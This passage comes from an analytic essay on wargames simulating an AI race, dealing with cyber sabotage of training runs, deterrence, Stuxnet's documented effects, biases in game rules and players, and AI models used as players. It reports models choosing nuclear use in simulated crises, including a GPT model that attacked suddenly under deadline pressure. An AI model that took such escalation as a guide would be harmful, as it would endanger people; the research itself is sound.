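The Tantalus results are the most systematic, but Letchford and colleagues originally designed the game for conflicts that did not threaten a country's existence. The team later added nuclear weapons. Even so, a player who gives up an attack loses some progress towards victory points, whereas a runner-up in an AI race might believe that it was giving up its independence, so threats that deter players may not deter a real runner-up.

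To test whether threats work, researchers could adapt the Tantalus rounds to an AI race. The leader would plan either ordinary research or a bid for dominance, and the runner-up would plan to hold back, spy, sabotage or bomb. Both could then make threats and revise their plans. The researchers would count separately how often a threat of sabotage stopped the bid and how often a threat of retaliation stopped the sabotage. They should also let some players revise their plans without receiving a threat, to see how many change their minds anyway.

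They could also tell a random half of the runners-up that the leader had backups and spare chips. If this reduced planned sabotage from 50% to 35%, about 170 runners-up in each half would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a team that has already run 394 games. Bombing would have to stay on the list of options, because otherwise a runner-up that would have switched from hacking to missiles would look like one that resilience had deterred.

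## How realistic are the games?

Games about an AI race probably make cyber sabotage look more attractive than it would be to a real government. The rules can let players attack with few resources, and the facilitator can let a single operation stop a whole project. Stuxnet, the best-documented case of covert sabotage against a strategic program, destroyed about a tenth of the machines at an Iranian uranium plant, and the plant kept running. But some features of the games discourage sabotage, and AI may make future attacks more effective than Stuxnet.

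### What the rules reward

Teams in Intelligence Rising have a reason to build up cyber power even if they never attack, because it can win them the game. Cyber power can also grow very quickly. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government nationalizes the technology company Baidu and gains a decisive cyber advantage. A real government might need years to get its hackers and the company's engineers to work well together.

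Secrecy further lowers the risk of attacking in a game. A real saboteur has to worry that the victim will find out, but in a game, discovery depends largely on what the facilitator reveals. Attacking on the final turn is also less risky, because the game ends before anyone has to live with the retaliation.

By contrast, the limit of two actions per turn probably makes attacks rarer than they would be in reality. A government can hack a rival, negotiate with it and pay for new data centers in the same week, but a team would have to give up one of these.

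The game also scores global stability out of 10. The score starts at 7, and in one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Players who see it drop may decide that peace is already lost and one more attack will hardly matter.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that wargames in general give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. People who have given up an afternoon to play want something to happen, even in situations where a real president may be relieved if nothing does.

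Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. To their chagrin, the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate.

### One attack under two sets of rules

If China launches a cyberattack to stop an American training run, and the two countries are equally strong in cyberspace, whether the attack works can depend entirely on the game's rules.

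The first set of rules resembles those of Intelligence Rising. Each side has a cyber score of 6 and adds the roll of a six-sided die. China succeeds if its total is higher, which happens in 15 of the 36 possible combinations, or 42% of the time. If it spends both of its actions on the attack, the chance of at least one success is 66%. A two-point lead in cyber score would raise the chance for a single attempt to 72%.

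The second set comes from the CSIS exercise with the AI agent Red Kraken. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports and logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team set up its defenses first, and Red Kraken responded.

To apply this rule to the training run, suppose each side has six tokens and there are three targets: the research network, the power supply and the software suppliers. If the United States puts four tokens on the network and one on each of the others, China can't break into the network, because that would take seven tokens, but it can cut the power with four. If the United States instead puts two tokens on each target, China can win at any one of them with five.

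| Rules | Attack on the research network succeeds | Attack on the power supply succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, with equal cyber scores | 42% | 42% |
| Tokens, with four defending the network | 0% | 100% |
| Tokens, spread evenly | 100% | 100% |

A Chinese team with the same aims would therefore behave differently in the two games. In the dice game, it might try to corrupt the training run secretly and hope for a good roll. In the token game, it would attack the power supply if the network were well defended, which counts as overt on the MAIM ladder. A reader comparing the records could wrongly conclude that the second team was more aggressive.

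The token rule also favors the attacker. The United States would need 12 tokens to make all three targets safe, twice as many as China has. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace and nine that the defender does. The token game includes the attacker's freedom to choose a target but leaves out some of the defender's advantages, such as monitoring and designing its own network.

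### Who plays

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Eight were fully remote. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risks.

These players probably find it easier than most politicians to believe that AI could give one country a decisive lead, which makes them more likely to see a rival's project as worth attacking. But they also tend to know the arguments for cooperation, which might lead them to negotiate first. Overall, they probably choose sabotage more often than politicians would, since a player who thinks of AI as just another industry has little reason to sabotage a rival's project.

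Western players also had to portray the Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players, who were mostly from the United States and Europe, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The researchers also doubt that feeling confident in a role meant playing it accurately. American players had trouble even switching between a Democratic and a Republican president, so playing a Chinese leader should be harder still.

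The players on the Chinese government and company teams usually sat and planned together, although the organizers had presented them as separate teams. This let China combine both teams' actions and cyber power in a joint attack. A real Chinese company might hesitate to risk its foreign business for such an operation. But the players generally portrayed China as consistent and careful about AI safety. Their portrayal may therefore have made a joint attack too easy to organize without making China seem especially reckless.

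The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and co-wrote the paper about it. One purpose of the game was to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. A facilitator who expects an AI race to end in conflict may be more willing to let an attack succeed. The facilitators also compared notes regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. These biases probably inflate the number of successful attacks in their account. They acknowledge the problem and would like other teams to develop and run similar games.

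### What Stuxnet achieved

When a cyber attack succeeds in a game, someone has to decide how much damage it does. In the Intelligence Rising example, the Chinese attackers hope to halt Alphabet's research. Stuxnet gives some idea of what covert sabotage has achieved in practice.

The Natanz plant in Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin extremely fast. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) explains how the Stuxnet worm could break them. It took over the devices that control the motors and sped up the centrifuges for 15 minutes, towards the speed at which their rotors would fly apart, then returned them to normal. About 27 days later, it ordered them to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

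The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on something like a USB stick. An AI developer that disconnects its research network from the internet would be vulnerable in the same way.

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or about 11.5% of the 8,692 it had at the peak. These centrifuges ordinarily broke at rates of up to 10% a year, so Stuxnet seems to have added roughly a year's worth of breakage within a few months. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues still considered faulty manufacturing a possible explanation, although they thought it did not easily explain the timing.

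The delay is harder to measure, but Stuxnet apparently slowed the program's growth without reducing its output. Natanz produced low-enriched uranium faster in the months when the centrifuges broke than before, though still far below the rate they were designed for. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted a later assessment by Albright and colleagues that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacements. CBS News reported that Iran probably had limited supplies of some of the metals it needed to make more centrifuges.

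If an AI developer lost 11.5% of its chips and could spread the work evenly over the rest, a 100-day training run would take 113 days. That delay might matter in a very close race, but it wouldn't halt the project. The comparison with centrifuges could understate the danger, though, because each group of centrifuges produces uranium whether or not the others work, while a subtle error in a training run can spoil the whole model. The developer's loss would then depend on how soon it notices the error and whether it has saved an earlier version.

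A game that resolves sabotage with one roll of a die reduces a campaign that can last years to a single event. Stuxnet, the worm used against Iranian centrifuges, went unnoticed for a long time and changed during that time. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* dates the attack to between 2007 and 2010, the year security researchers discovered the worm. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* describes an earlier version that closed valves on the centrifuges instead of changing their speed.

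Iran did not go to war over the attack, and it played down the damage. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said in November 2010 that Iran had caught the worm before it could do any harm. Within a week, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. Iran also shut down many centrifuges that the worm had not destroyed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

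The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges did not lead to war, which gives some support to ranking covert sabotage below war. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and Israel, which many security experts suspected of the attack, and it could replace the centrifuges and carry on. A powerful country that thought it had just lost a decisive lead in AI would have more reason and more means to retaliate.

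Stuxnet did not remove the reason for attacking Natanz either. In 2020, an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, and an explosion and blackout followed in 2021. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the strikes had set the nuclear program back significantly. None of this shows that the sabotage led to the bombing, and the sabotage may even have postponed it. But in a game that ended soon after the first attack, Stuxnet would have counted as sabotage that stayed short of war.

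### Which limits AI may lift

Stuxnet's modest results were fairly typical. Lohn notes that many people consider the effects of past cyber attacks small and reversible, though this view may undervalue the information that spies collect. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them tactically. He says this is because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules get in their way, and they can't assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

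Sulmeyer expects AI agents to mainly ease the shortage of experts. Just Security suggests that a single deployment of autonomous hacking agents might do the work of an organization, and that an attacker could run many copies against different targets at once. Small AI models on the victim's computers could make decisions without waiting for instructions.

However, having more hackers doesn't necessarily make each attack more predictable. Suppose each attempt to disrupt a rival's training run has a 10% chance of success and a 2% chance of accidentally causing serious damage, such as a regional blackout. Ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success and an 18% chance of at least one such accident. AI could therefore make sabotage more likely both to work and to go further than the attacker intended.

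Sabotage attempts may not be independent, because a victim that discovers one can use AI to look for the others. Lohn thinks AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, with no single answer about which side benefits more. Game designers could reflect this by letting teams with better AI make more attempts, each with its own risk of discovery or accident, instead of just giving them a higher cyber score.

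### AI models as players

AI models can play hundreds of games in the time people need for one. This would greatly help researchers count rare events such as sabotage, but it's unclear why the models play as they do.

League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over an old border dispute. The models avoided war, both in the first version and in a second where Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

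These results differ sharply from those of *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' training text is responsible, because strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more. But their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. In the first two versions, players chose their own goals and could make any move instead of picking from a menu. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running the game a few hundred times with the same model, varying each feature separately.

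In games with human players, a designer who tells the runner-up's team to stop its rival from reaching advanced AI first has almost ordered it to attack. Any sabotage that follows may be weak evidence of what the players would have done if they had set their own goals.

A deadline can have a similar effect. Payne's *Shall we play a game?*, from King's College London, describes how one of OpenAI's GPT models stayed passive in long games while its opponents wore it down, but suddenly launched a devastating nuclear attack under deadline pressure. People might not behave this way, but the result is a good reason to test whether the final turn of an AI race game produces attacks that an open-ended game would not.

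CSIS trained Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the third round, it tried to corrupt the data that American planners used for logistics, which is similar to corrupting a training run. CSIS considers it effective at mimicking Beijing, but the exercise can't test whether Chinese leaders would act the same way. The agent also had a narrower task, because the rules gave each side resources to distribute among the targets, so it had to decide where to attack rather than whether to. Its training examples don't cover that choice either, because a record of past operations leaves out the ones that Chinese leaders considered and rejected.

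In other games, the designers build restraint into the AI player. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes AI adversaries that simulate a state's decisions using, among other things, its "escalation thresholds". Such an AI can be a good opponent in a training exercise, but if a designer has set the point at which it escalates, the game can't show where that point is for a real government.

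AI models can't stand in for human leaders even when nobody has set a threshold for them. A model has no family in a city that might be attacked and no office to lose. Running the same model a thousand times doesn't remove its biases, because every copy shares them. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history like this is a poor guide to an AI race, because no such race has happened before.

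Nobody can correct for these biases by comparing the models' choices with real decisions in a nuclear war, because no two states have fought one. The error may be towards too much violence. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, cites a 2021 study in which heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

League and Dawson are right that the models' behavior is still worth studying, since leaders may increasingly rely on AI advisers. But to learn how AI advice affects restraint, researchers would have to compare human teams with and without an AI adviser. They could also use AI players to rehearse a game before recruiting people. If every model attacks as soon as it reads a particular sentence in the briefing, the designers should probably rewrite that sentence.

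### The same attack with a different lead

An experiment could directly test whether players' restraint depends on how large they think their lead is. Each team would play the cabinet of the country that is ahead in AI. All teams would learn that someone had secretly corrupted their country's most important training run, which killed nobody but delayed the project by three months, and that their intelligence agencies were 80% sure the rival did it.

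The researchers would give every team the same briefing except for one paragraph, assigned at random. Half the teams would read that the country that finishes second will catch up within a year, and the other half would read that the country that finishes first will probably stay ahead for good. If the teams told to expect a lasting lead used armed force more often, that belief would be the reason.

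Teams should describe their response in their own words instead of choosing from a list that the researchers have already divided into mild and severe options. Fischerkeller objected to the earlier survey partly because it used such a list. People who don't know which briefing a team received would then sort the responses into no retaliation, cyber retaliation and armed force.

If 10% of teams used armed force when the lead was temporary and 30% did when it was permanent, the researchers would need about 62 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four players per team, that is 496 people, fewer than played the nuclear wargame by Schneider and colleagues. If the rate rose only from 10% to 20%, they would need about 199 teams per group, or almost 1,600 people.

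Wargames cost more than surveys, but their players have to face the consequences of their choices. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that this makes players behave more like real decision-makers. Teams should therefore play a second round in which the rival responds, without being told which round is the last. They should not earn points for cyber power or for winning the race. The facilitators should follow a script and should not have designed the game. Ideally, researchers would also run the game with officials in several countries, including China.

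Two additions would make the experiment more useful. Other teams could play the runner-up, with the same two briefings and access to the leader's network, to show whether a decisive lead makes sabotage more likely. Some victims could also learn that a bomb, not a hacker, had caused the same three-month delay without killing anyone. If players responded much more harshly to the bomb when the lead was temporary, but equally harshly to both attacks when it was permanent, then they would see cyber sabotage as less serious than physical attack only when the stakes were low. Detecting this pattern would take many more teams.

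The experiment works only if players believe the briefing. Before telling players about the attack, the researchers should ask each one how likely it is that the first country to finish would stay ahead for good. If the average answer is 65% in one group and 70% in the other, similar responses to the attack would show only that the briefing had changed few players' minds.
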